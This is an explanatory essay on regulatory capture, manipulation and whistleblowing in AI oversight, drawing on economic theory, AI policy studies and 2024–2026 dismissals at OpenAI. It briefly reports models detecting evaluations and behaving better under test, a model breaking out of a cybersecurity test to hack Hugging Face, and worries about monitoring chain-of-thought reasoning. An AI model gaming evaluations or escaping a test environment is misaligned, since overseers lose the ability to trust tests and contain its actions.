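# Can oversight of AI development resist capture and manipulation?

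## What would it take to correct a dangerous course in AI development?

Most developers, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, work in the United States or China. Their products can bring large benefits and serious dangers. Some dangers come from users, as when a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Others come from the research itself, since a model that automates AI research could produce successors that nobody has had time to examine.

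In Big Think's *Institutions' Role in Governing AI*, a short lesson for a general audience, the historian Yuval Noah Harari starts from the point that nobody can list the dangers of AI in advance. He puts little trust in fixed rules and more in institutions that can find and fix their own mistakes. His example is elections, in which voters give power to one party, decide that they made a mistake, and try another.

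A correction channel is a way for people to notice that AI development is going dangerously wrong and make it change course. These channels include employees who speak up, company boards, outside evaluators, lawmakers and regulators, courts, the press and voters. It is harder to tell whether they would work when somebody powerful wants them to fail than whether they exist.

### The steps and the channels

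Correcting a dangerous course takes four steps. Someone must detect the danger, the finding must reach people who can act on it, those people must decide to change something, and someone must enforce the decision even if the developer is unwilling.

Suppose an engineer finds that a new model gives a novice usable help with a pathogen. The result has to reach a chief executive, a board or a public agency without anyone playing it down along the way. Whoever receives it has to judge it serious enough to hold back a product on which the company has spent heavily. Somebody then has to make sure the model stays off the market after attention has moved on.

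Political theorists break accountability down in a similar way. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses three conditions from the scholar Mark Bovens: outsiders can observe conduct, a competent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences. Rost judges that American regulation of medical devices containing AI meets all three. The Food and Drug Administration reviews the devices before sale, keeps a database of adverse events, consults advisory committees and can issue recalls.

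In criminal sentencing, correction has been piecemeal. COMPAS, a commercial program, estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and its maker treats the method as a trade secret. Reporters at ProPublica still found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Wisconsin's Supreme Court confined the program to an advisory role, and several jurisdictions restricted or dropped tools of this kind, but there is still no systematic way to report or investigate errors. Rost was the only person to rate these cases and offers the ratings as hypotheses; the facts about who could do what are firmer.

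The channels differ in which steps they can perform.

| Channel | Detect | Pass on | Decide | Enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Often first | Yes, inside or outside the company | No | Only by refusing work |
| Company boards | Mostly through managers | Yes | Yes, for their own company | Yes, by replacing executives |
| Outside evaluators | Yes, as far as their access goes | Yes, as far as their contract allows | No | No |
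| Lawmakers and regulators | Yes, if the law gives them reports or inspections | Yes, through hearings and warnings | Yes | Yes, through orders and fines |
| Courts | Little, mainly through documents in a lawsuit | Yes, through the public record | Yes, in cases that others bring | Yes, through injunctions and damages |
| Press | Yes, with sources | Yes | No | No |
| Voters | Rarely | Through protest and petition | At elections | By removing officials |

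An outside evaluator is an organisation separate from the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. Evaluators and the developer's employees are closest to the danger but have the least power to stop it. Boards, courts and voters can make major decisions, but they depend on others for information. Only lawmakers and regulators can carry out every step of correcting a dangerous course, and only where a statute lets them look inside the companies.

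That last condition matters a good deal to Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI development. He argues in *The Closing Window* that without information from inside the companies, officials might not even know that a catastrophically dangerous model existed before its developer released it. He proposes mandatory reports on capabilities and incidents, protection for whistleblowers, third-party audits and perhaps resident inspectors like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. All of these would strengthen the early steps of detecting a danger and passing the information on, but they would not make anyone more willing to decide what to do about it.

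### Why a chain of good steps can fail

As a hypothetical example, if each of the four steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would work about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so the process would fail more often than it succeeded. For the process to work 90% of the time, each step would have to work about 97% of the time. Strong steps can't make up for a weak one. If three steps worked 95% of the time and one worked 30% of the time, all four would work about 26% of the time.

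Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied this problem in *Implementation* (1973), which followed a federal programme that disappointed its backers in Oakland, California. *The EDA in Oakland*, a review of the book, highlights what they called "the complexity of joint action". The programme needed approvals from many participants, who then had to maintain their agreements. Taken literally, this model implies that almost no federal programme should succeed, yet some do. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 2008) describes this paradox.

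Part of the answer is that the steps may not be independent. If four steps that each succeed 80% of the time tend to succeed on the same occasions, all four can succeed as much as 80% of the time, but if their failures always fall on different occasions, that drops to 20%. People can also retry a step that fails. If every step gets a second, independent attempt, its chance of success rises from 80% to 96%, and the chance that all four succeed rises to about 85%. But second attempts take time, and a dismissed employee seldom gets one.

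Deliberate opposition threatens correction more than accidents do, because an opponent can target whichever step is easiest to break, rather than hitting one at random. A developer has no need to hide a finding if its allies choose the official who will decide whether to act on it. Even if the decision goes against the developer, it can carry on if the agency that must enforce the decision has no staff. Parallel channels give a warning more ways to get through, provided that no single cause can close them all.

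### Capture, manipulation and pressure

Capture means that a watchdog or decision process comes to serve the interests of a party it should check, at the public's expense. Manipulation means giving it false, selective or misleading information, so that it decides wrongly while still looking independent. For example, an evaluator is captured if it softens its report to keep a large client. It is manipulated if it honestly tests a model that behaves better under test than in use. This can happen without any human planning it because, as Rost notes, recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour.

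Pressure is anything that increases what people gain by disabling a channel or lose by using it, such as money at stake, a close rival, or war. Pressure alone doesn't disable a channel, but it gives people a reason to attempt capture or manipulation.

Most scholarship on capture concerns industries and the agencies that regulate them, and scholars disagree about how broadly to define it. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, cited in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), applies the term to the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form, which would make nearly all successful lobbying capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) use a much narrower definition, under which an industry captures regulation when, by its own intent and action, it repeatedly turns the rules or their application away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone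 who alleges capture should therefore offer an account of the public interest that others could prove wrong, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry deliberately acted in ways that could plausibly have caused the shift. Showing that a company had a motive or gained from a policy is not enough.

The narrower definition is more useful for AI because it separates failures that need different remedies. Suppose an agency lets a dangerous model onto the market. If the legislature never funded testing, the cause is neglect, and money would help. If the testers misread their results, the cause is incompetence. If the developer openly argued for approval and the agency weighed its arguments and agreed, that is ordinary lobbying, even if the agency was wrong. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rightly treats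 such advocacy as a legitimate right, and adds that capture need not involve corruption. The agency is captured if the developer has influenced it so much that it would have approved the model whatever the tests found.

Carpenter and Moss accept that their strict standard may miss real cases of capture, since industries rarely document their attempts to influence a regulator. The public interest is also hard to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter proposes one way to measure it, by what the legislature intended when it passed the statute. Capture then ranges from weak to strong depending on how far policy has strayed from that intent. This measure is often unavailable for AI, because many places have no statute on the most capable models.

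Governments, as well as companies, can capture an oversight body. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) calls the regulator itself a threat that proposals for governing AI rarely confront. Those in power can use the body against their critics or to favour a company that does what they want, and the public then loses its protection just as it would if a developer controlled the agency.

### Why timing matters

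A slow channel for correction may be good enough when a mistake can wait, but some mistakes in AI cannot. Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development and sorts them by how hard each would be to undo. He marks five as almost impossible to reverse, including the training of a catastrophically dangerous model. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy, and ordinary training leaves many copies on many machines. Even a developer that deleted every copy could not prove to a rival state that it had done so.

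Barnett classes company influence over politics as reversible. But a government that shakes off an industry's influence after five years can regain its independent judgement without being able to take back what the industry released in the meantime. Barnett bases his classification on argument, not measurement, and concedes that nobody can say where the points of no return lie. He concludes that governments should act before the signals are clear.

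Acting early is also risky, because a government that knows little may write bad rules and then be stuck with them. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments build the capacity to regulate now, through reporting rules, whistleblower channels and testing expertise, and wait to impose heavy restrictions until they are clearly needed. They expect the main cost to be taxpayers' money. Their plan assumes that the new bodies will still be independent when those restrictions are needed.

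According to a more far-reaching argument, advanced AI could make institutions so stable that an uncorrected error becomes permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the fullest version in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They define a feature of the future as locked in once real uncertainty about how it will turn out has narrowed to a much smaller set of possibilities.

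They ask first why regimes have fallen in the past. Foreign armies invade. Leaders die, and their successors want something else. New technology favours new values, as printing favoured Protestantism. Soldiers and police stop obeying. A dominant power with AGI could close each of these exits:

- It could store its goals digitally, in many places at once. If each of five copies had a one-in-a-hundred chance of damage, the majority would be wrong about once in 100,000 cases.
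- When a new situation raised doubts about what the founders wanted, it could start up an unaltered copy of the original AI system and ask.
- Loyal AI systems that never age could do the work of soldiers, officials and power-station crews, so that a strike or mutiny by humans would threaten nothing. Others could watch the population.

With no outside rival left, such an institution could pursue its aims for at least millions of years. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that this is feasible. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to give an AI system exactly the goals its makers intend, and that the goals might drift as the system learns. They also point out that a stable institution need not be tyrannical, since it could resist every source of change except, say, voting. Correcting a dangerous course therefore depends on whether the channels for correction also last.

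A milder form of this worry does not require a world ruler. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the possibility that AI agents could enforce the law perfectly, which could obstruct attempts to reform it, and that whichever company or government directs the agents could gain great legal power. Leaders could also entrench themselves in stages. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their position for ten years, use that time to secure twenty more, and then use those twenty to secure forty. The point of no return would then come long before anyone had the technology for permanent rule.

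Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson's reply to an earlier book by MacAskill, gives the main reason to doubt that values could be locked in permanently. Hanson argues that things that do not die still change. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members many times over, but their values shift, and software rots even though it does not age. Many immortal agents could also keep competing with one another. Permanent lock-in would therefore require a single power to take over everything and keep its values fixed, and Hanson thinks the sudden leap in AI ability that might allow this is unlikely. Holden Karnofsky relies on lock-in for his argument that this century is the most important one, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he lists it among the argument's weakest points and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

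MacAskill's later essay gives a partial answer. History has kept changing because of forces such as mortality and conquest, which AI may remove, and a single country could entrench its order at home without ruling the world. This makes lock-in a possibility worth guarding against, but doesn't show that it is likely, and it would still require a degree of control over AI goals that nobody has achieved. The case for correcting errors in time doesn't depend on lock-in being likely. A copied model can't be recalled under either Hanson's or MacAskill's assumptions, and a bad regime that lasted only fifty years would be bad enough to be worth preventing. Hanson also gives a warning that applies directly to oversight, which is that a central power strong enough to hold everyone else back may itself become impossible to change.

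### What would show that a channel holds

A hotline, a board's right of veto or a statute shows that somebody designed a channel for correction. To know that the channel can withstand pressure, one would want to see a case where somebody used it against a powerful interest, the interest lost something it wanted as a result, and the channel survived. Rost makes "demonstrated enforcement" a condition of accountability, which covers part of this test.

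Oversight has to be tested against a powerful developer, because nearly any regulator can discipline a small firm. The developer also has to lose something significant, such as a contract, its planned release date, or enough money in fines that investors notice. It loses nothing by agreeing to a test it expects to pass. Whether the overseers survive takes longer to judge, because retaliation often comes after the headlines. A year later, the evaluator should still have access, the employee who spoke up should still be able to find work in the field, and the agency should still have its powers and budget.

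A channel without such a record may still be sound, because developers sometimes behave well when they expect enforcement, which leaves little to enforce. But a hotline may be quiet either because employees have nothing to report or because they are afraid to call, so a lack of calls doesn't show whether it works. And a channel that has held up when the stakes were modest has been shown to withstand only that level of pressure.

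## Why do watchdogs come to serve those they watch?

Most of what scholars know about regulatory capture comes from railways, airlines, banks and oil companies, which were trying to influence their regulators long before AI. Economists explain capture by what companies and officials stand to gain. Others add that officials who work alongside an industry for years may come to share its views without any reward. The remedy depends on which explanation applies, because a rule against bribery won't stop officials from adopting an industry's views.

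### Concentrated gains and scattered losses

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily ...". Many economists at the time believed that governments regulate industries to protect the public, and that harmful rules are either mistakes or trade-offs made for some other goal. Scholars now identify the idea of "regulatory capture" with Stigler's article, although he never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

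Stigler began with a resource the state has and companies lack, the power to compel. An industry can use that power to get cash subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Cash is often the least attractive of these. Stigler's example was the American limit on oil imports, which cost consumers $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. If the aim was to protect domestic supply in case of war, a tariff would have done it more cheaply and sent the profits to the Treasury. He reckoned the industry would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that refiners would have had to share the subsidy with every newcomer.

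Five billion dollars spread over some 200 million Americans came to about $25 each. Few people would study oil policy to save $25 a year, and fewer would organise a campaign. The refiners had far more at stake and were few enough to act together. ProMarket (2021) recounts that Stigler took this point from the economist Mancur Olson, who had argued that small groups with a large stake per member organise more easily than large groups with a small one.

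Elections don't correct the imbalance, because voters choose a representative on many issues at once. Stigler pointed out that a legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies, and cannot stay in office on the votes of people who each mildly dislike one of those favours. Dangerous AI fits this pattern closely, because a developer that has to withhold a finished model loses a large sum at once, while each member of the public gains a small reduction in a risk that is hard to see.

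Stigler's evidence was weaker than his conclusion. He tested whether American states licensed an occupation earlier where its members were more numerous and more concentrated in cities, which should have made them better at lobbying. Over half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he conceded that the results were "not robust". A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness. Later economists, especially Sam Peltzman, allowed for officials who balance competing interests and do not always side with business.

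One of Stigler's smaller findings supports that correction. States with more livestock per rural resident licensed veterinarians later. Farmers were the vets' main customers and had reason to resist a rule that would raise their bills. An industry gets its way most easily when no organised group opposes it.

### The price of an inspector's silence

A legislature depends on an agency to find out what companies are doing, and the agency may keep what it finds to itself. Stigler left this problem out by treating government as a single seller of favours. Laffont and Tirole (1988) modelled it mathematically in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1991.

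The model has three parties: a firm, an agency and Congress. The firm knows whether its costs are high or low. Congress doesn't know, and the agency sometimes finds out. A low-cost firm wants Congress to keep thinking its costs may be high, because Congress will then pay it more. The agency cannot forge evidence, but it can claim to have found nothing. The firm will therefore pay the agency to stay silent, up to what that silence is worth to the firm.

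Firms seldom pay officials in cash. Laffont and Tirole list other rewards, such as the hope of a later job in the industry, friendships, and the industry's restraint in not criticising the agency in public. They quote J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defence, who warned that an officer who controls contractors too firmly may damage his chance of a second career with them. Both kinds of payment are wasteful, because an official would rather have money than dinners of the same value, and a bribe brings the risk of prosecution. In the model, giving the agency a benefit worth $1 therefore costs the firm $(1 + λ), where λ (lambda) stands for the waste. If the agency's silence is worth *S* to the firm, the agency can receive at most *S* ÷ (1 + λ) for it.

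Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inspector finds a dangerous flaw in a new AI model, and that the inspector's silence is worth $100 million to the developer. Only a fifth of what the developer spends reaches the inspector as benefit, so λ is 4. The developer will spend up to $100 million, so the inspector can receive up to $20 million in benefit. Unless reporting the flaw is worth at least that much to the inspector, the two can strike a deal that leaves both better off.

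| What silence is worth to the developer | Reporting must be worth, if a fifth gets through | Reporting must be worth, if a twentieth gets through |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $20 million | $5 million |
| $1 billion | $200 million | $50 million |
| $10 billion | $2 billion | $500 million |

The reward needed to keep an inspector honest rises in proportion to the value of the product. Strict ethics rules reduce it by wasting more of what a company spends on influence, but a product worth ten times as much still requires ten times the reward. An inspector's salary, professional pride and conscience do not grow with the model's value, so an arrangement that worked for a modest product may fail for a very valuable one. The formula marks the point beyond which the system relies on inspectors' character. It doesn't predict that they will give in, since many people would refuse any offer.

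Adding inspectors reduces the reward each one needs to report. If five people independently hold the same evidence and any one of them can report it, the developer has to bribe all five. Its $100 million then yields at most $4 million for each inspector, so a reward above $4 million is enough to defeat the deal. This advantage disappears if one superior can order all five to keep quiet.

Laffont and Tirole's main answer is to reduce what a low-cost firm gains by passing for a high-cost one. In their model, Congress can do this by reimbursing more of the firm's actual costs and rewarding it less for being efficient, but the firm then has less reason to cut costs. AI rules face a similar trade-off. If a failed test means a month of repairs instead of a ban, the developer has less reason to suppress the result, but also less reason to make the model safe before the test.

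In the 1991 version of their theory, Laffont and Tirole also show that an interest group has more power when it gains from regulation that leaves the legislature knowing much less than the industry. AI developers know far more about their models than any government does, so a developer with something to hide starts from a strong position. Their theory assumes that Congress serves the public, which Laffont and Tirole call an oversimplification. It explains how an inspector might be captured, but not what happens when election spending has already shaped the legislature that the inspector reports to.

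### When nobody has to be paid

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. The commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, he wrote, but that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He added that the older such a body became, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things".

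Scholars and senators have quoted the letter as proof that the earliest American regulators were captured. Carpenter and Moss object that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected to happen. But the process he described is plausible. Officials meet the companies every week and almost never meet the public. They learn the subject from industry experts and come to share those experts' sense of which worries are serious.

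Officials may come to serve the people they regulate because they feel they belong to the same group, move in the same social circles, or look up to them. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues call this cultural capture. They interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in early 2024, and seven raised the influence of status. One described executives who dismissed outside experts as old and out of date, and who said that the engineers who build AI aren't afraid of it. Another said that elected officials like to be seen with "the cool tech CEO". None of the experts suggested that AI regulators had come to identify with the industry, as some scholars believe bank regulators did with finance, but there were few AI regulators at the time.

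Raising the reward for reporting does little here, because an inspector who sincerely thinks a warning sign is trivial has nothing to report. A better remedy is to include overseers who did not learn the subject from the industry. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise inside government and civil society, and funding it independently. This will be hard to do quickly. One of their interviewees compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when most credible experts either worked in the industry or would want to join it after leaving government.

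### What the evidence on AI can show

Capture, as Carpenter and Moss strictly define it, takes a good deal of evidence to prove. They compare the usual evidence to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before the father's murder, which makes the son a suspect but isn't enough to convict him. For example, a member of the Federal Communications Commission left for a senior job at the cable company Comcast just over a year after the agency had made a series of industry-friendly decisions. Capture could explain this, but so could several other things.

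The two main studies of capture in AI mostly list ways it might happen. Wei and colleagues interviewed congressional staffers, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, but did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

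| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: shaping which questions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting facts | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Companies can set the agenda subtly. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds", and likened this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Interviewees also described companies warning of losing a race with China, or steering discussion toward chatbots and away from police and military uses. Only four of the 17 interviewees called donations and gifts an important channel of influence at the time.

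Interviews suit this subject because only insiders see much of the influence. But a count of 15 out of 17 shows how many experts thought a channel important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. Showing interviewees a list may also have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not think American policy on general-purpose AI reflected capture at the time, though many worried about the level of industry influence.

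Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, used news reports instead. Seven experts met weekly for ten months and listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, the revolving door between government and industry, and "ethics washing", which means posing as a guardian of safety while doing little about it. The team then found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, appears in both studies. He took a stake in the AI developer Mistral and, according to Wei and colleagues' interviewees, lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted the company from requirements.

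The count depends heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. Twenty-five came from a collection about capture that the researchers had shared among themselves. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits, sampled after a search that returned more than 24,000 results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-picked articles and 3% of the Reuters ones. Two people read each article separately, and they marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common in 35. They settled their differences by discussion.

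The list of mechanisms also includes conduct that is not capture in the strict sense. Some of the most common entries were companies disregarding or misreading existing law on copyright, privacy, competition and labour. A company that breaks copyright law may deserve punishment, but it has not captured anyone unless it has also influenced the authorities who let it off. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not set out to measure the extent or causes of capture, and that their results cannot link any mechanism to what regulators eventually did. This fits poorly with their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. The study is better read as a catalogue of tactics and the arguments used alongside them. The most common argument was that "regulation stifles innovation".

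Neither study measures how often industry influence changed a policy. The formal record of rulemaking comes a little closer to doing so, since American agencies must invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before finalizing it. People have long feared that companies use this stage to overwhelm regulators with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using 2,664 substantial comments submitted to 40 federal consultations on AI.

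They found little sign of it. Universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Self-citation was common everywhere, but 38 organisations, including civil society groups and universities as well as companies, accounted for more than half of it.

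A citation count misses some of what a company can offer, such as data about its own systems that nobody else has published. Tran and colleagues also don't know what effect any comment had, because many of the consultations have produced no rule. The earlier research they review, on other subjects, suggests that businesses have more influence than others on final rules, and that agencies often mention comments mainly to protect themselves in court. In one study of 854 rules, about two-thirds of the references to comments came with no change to the binding text. If companies are winning the argument over AI, they are probably doing so outside the public comment process.

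### The charge that safety rules are themselves capture

Some opponents of AI regulation use the theory of capture to argue against safety rules. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its co-founder Marc Andreessen did so in 2023. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the developer Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson argues that new technologies since the printing press have provoked alarm, which has led to hasty laws. Officials cannot know enough about a fast-moving technology to write good rules, he says, so they rely on the largest companies, which have the strongest reason to shape the result. The rules are then hard to change, because the process is slow and legally risky for agencies. Dickinson would instead rely on existing general law, such as fraud, contract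 and negligence law, and let courts adapt it case by case.

The argument rests mainly on compliance costs, which weigh more heavily on small companies. If a safety regime costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.05% of that revenue, and a start-up with $10 million pays half. Stigler gave earlier examples of regulators keeping out new competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board, created in 1938, had not approved a single new major airline by the time he was writing, and he said federal deposit insurers had cut the rate of new bank openings by 60%.

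Groups other than AI developers could also benefit from capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, universities and health providers, any of whom might want a regulator to slow it down. Stigler described a close precedent. When lorries began to compete with American railways, states limited their weight. In Texas and Louisiana, a lorry that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, could carry only 7,000 pounds, while one that served a single station could carry 14,000.

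Critics who want stronger regulation argue instead that appeals to safety can serve AI companies. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that technical claims about safety can divert oversight toward voluntary standards that suit the companies. In *AI Safety* (2024), Deepak P. worries that the language of safety gives exploitative AI "a veneer of safety". Some of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed had seen companies set the agenda for regulation by publishing their own safety policies.

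These accusations are made in similar terms but imply different kinds of rules. A developer that wants to shut out rivals needs strict, binding rules that are expensive to follow, while one that wants to escape oversight needs weak or optional rules. A single rule might partly serve both aims, but evidence that the industry has weakened a law counts against the claim that it wrote the law to exclude start-ups.

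Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that industry would bring about rules that were too weak, or none at all. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition. One of them said that regulatory barriers hardly matter next to "billion-dollar training runs". Another thought that developers weren't trying to build such barriers because they had yet to turn their products into successful businesses, which was a better reason in early 2024 than it is now. But the cost of training deters only companies that want to build rival models of the same size. Regulatory barriers could still matter to a small company that adapts someone else's model and would have to meet the same rules.

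A rule's burden on small firms is also weak evidence that large firms intended it. Economists found that American workplace safety and environmental rules had cost small firms more than large ones, and concluded that large firms had used the rules against their smaller competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that this infers a purpose from an effect. A rule can also survive for years because the public likes it or because Congress finds it hard to change anything. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's view that requirements to prove drugs safe and effective, and the bank safety rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, burdened small firms most even where they may have done good on balance. An AI safety rule could likewise be worth having and still help the companies that lobbied for it.

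Those who allege capture have interests too. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some corporate complaints about capture, and an investor in AI companies gains if there are no rules. These interests don't make their complaints wrong, any more than Anthropic's commercial interest makes its warnings wrong.

### A test for both sides

Stigler's analysis of oil import quotas suggests a fairer test than guessing at motives. He asked whether another measure would have met the stated aim, national defence, with less benefit to the industry. A tariff would have done so, but the industry obtained quotas. The same test works on anyone who argues for or against an AI safety rule.

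The first step is to state what the rule should prevent in terms someone could check, such as the release of a model that gives novices usable help with a pathogen. The next is to look for a version that would prevent it at the least cost to small rivals, and see how each side responds. A developer that campaigns for licensing but resists an exemption for small companies looks like Stigler's refiners, as does one that supports only rules it already follows. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested that large companies may want such rules because they add no new costs for them and force competitors up to their level. An investor who opposes a rule for the sake of start-ups should be content with a version that exempts them, and one who fights that version as well has some other reason for objecting.

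California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic supported it. That fits poorly with the charge that Anthropic wanted to crush small competitors. But the law largely requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which Anthropic and its main rivals were already doing, so the company gave up little by supporting it. Its support would be stronger evidence of good faith if the law had stopped it from doing something it wanted to do.

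The last step is to establish whether the pressure changed the decision. Comparing drafts from before and after a company intervened can show whether the text moved toward the company's position and away from the stated aim. The aim has to be identified first, because a change the company requested may still be an improvement. The comparison also depends on knowing what companies ask for privately, and Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

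## Can employees raise an alarm without being punished?

Employees hear what a company says in private, and they usually see a dangerous test result before outsiders do. They also depend on the company for their salary, their standing in a small field and often much of their wealth, because developers pay partly in shares. One of twelve former OpenAI employees who filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company told Fortune that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI shares, and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won (Goldman, 2025).

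In Laffont and Tirole's model, a company with something to hide must find a way to pay an inspector to stay silent. An employee who holds shares needs no such payment, because staying silent protects the shares' value.

### How a company can keep its staff quiet

The plainest way to silence employees is a contract. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. He refused, which put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, an argument for stronger laws. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A company spokesperson said it had cancelled such terms for all current and former employees in May 2024 (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s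 not silencing staff*, 2024).

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of them came from OpenAI, where four still worked, and two from Google DeepMind. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. As Sherry recounts in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, they asked AI companies to:

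- stop making or enforcing agreements that bar criticism of the company;
- set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and with regulators;
- support open criticism, so long as it keeps trade secrets safe;
- refrain from retaliating against anyone who goes public after the official channels have failed.

OpenAI's promise to cancel its old terms met part of the first demand, but outsiders had trouble checking whether the company had kept it. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers said they had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, that the company's agreements illegally restricted staff from approaching federal regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley's staff asked OpenAI for its employment agreements but had not received them by the start of August.

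A developer can also dismiss people over the way they handled information. OpenAI reportedly dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for alleged leaks, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Aschenbrenner says the leak allegation was a pretext and that OpenAI dismissed him for taking security concerns to the board. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation.

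Vague rules make that proof even harder. Safety researchers handle confidential material every day, and some have to discuss it with outsiders as part of their work. If nobody has written down what they may share, an employer who wants to get rid of one of them can probably find a breach, and an honest employer who punishes a real breach will look the same.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let outside evaluators from METR and Redwood Research examine its records of the incident. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

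Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigation. He had also argued for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers can read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour, but some newer designs make that harder. Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the hack and worked on the same monitoring problem, which brought him into regular contact with outside experts. Jasmine Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up.

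OpenAI's first statement accused three people it did not name of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On 9 October its research leaders said in a note, printed by Financial Express, that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". They denied that the decision had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator.

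All three rejected this. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces Korbak's post, which describes a meeting with the head of safety, after which a guard took his badge and walked him out. He wrote that OpenAI told him only orally that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and gave no details of what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied doing.

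Wang's case concerned an executive's email inbox, which she said OpenAI had given her access to for recruiting. She said the IT department had not acted when she asked it to remove the access. She then opened a sensitive email by mistake, told the executive at once and repeated her request to IT. The three also denied being the source of a news report about OpenAI's harder-to-monitor designs.

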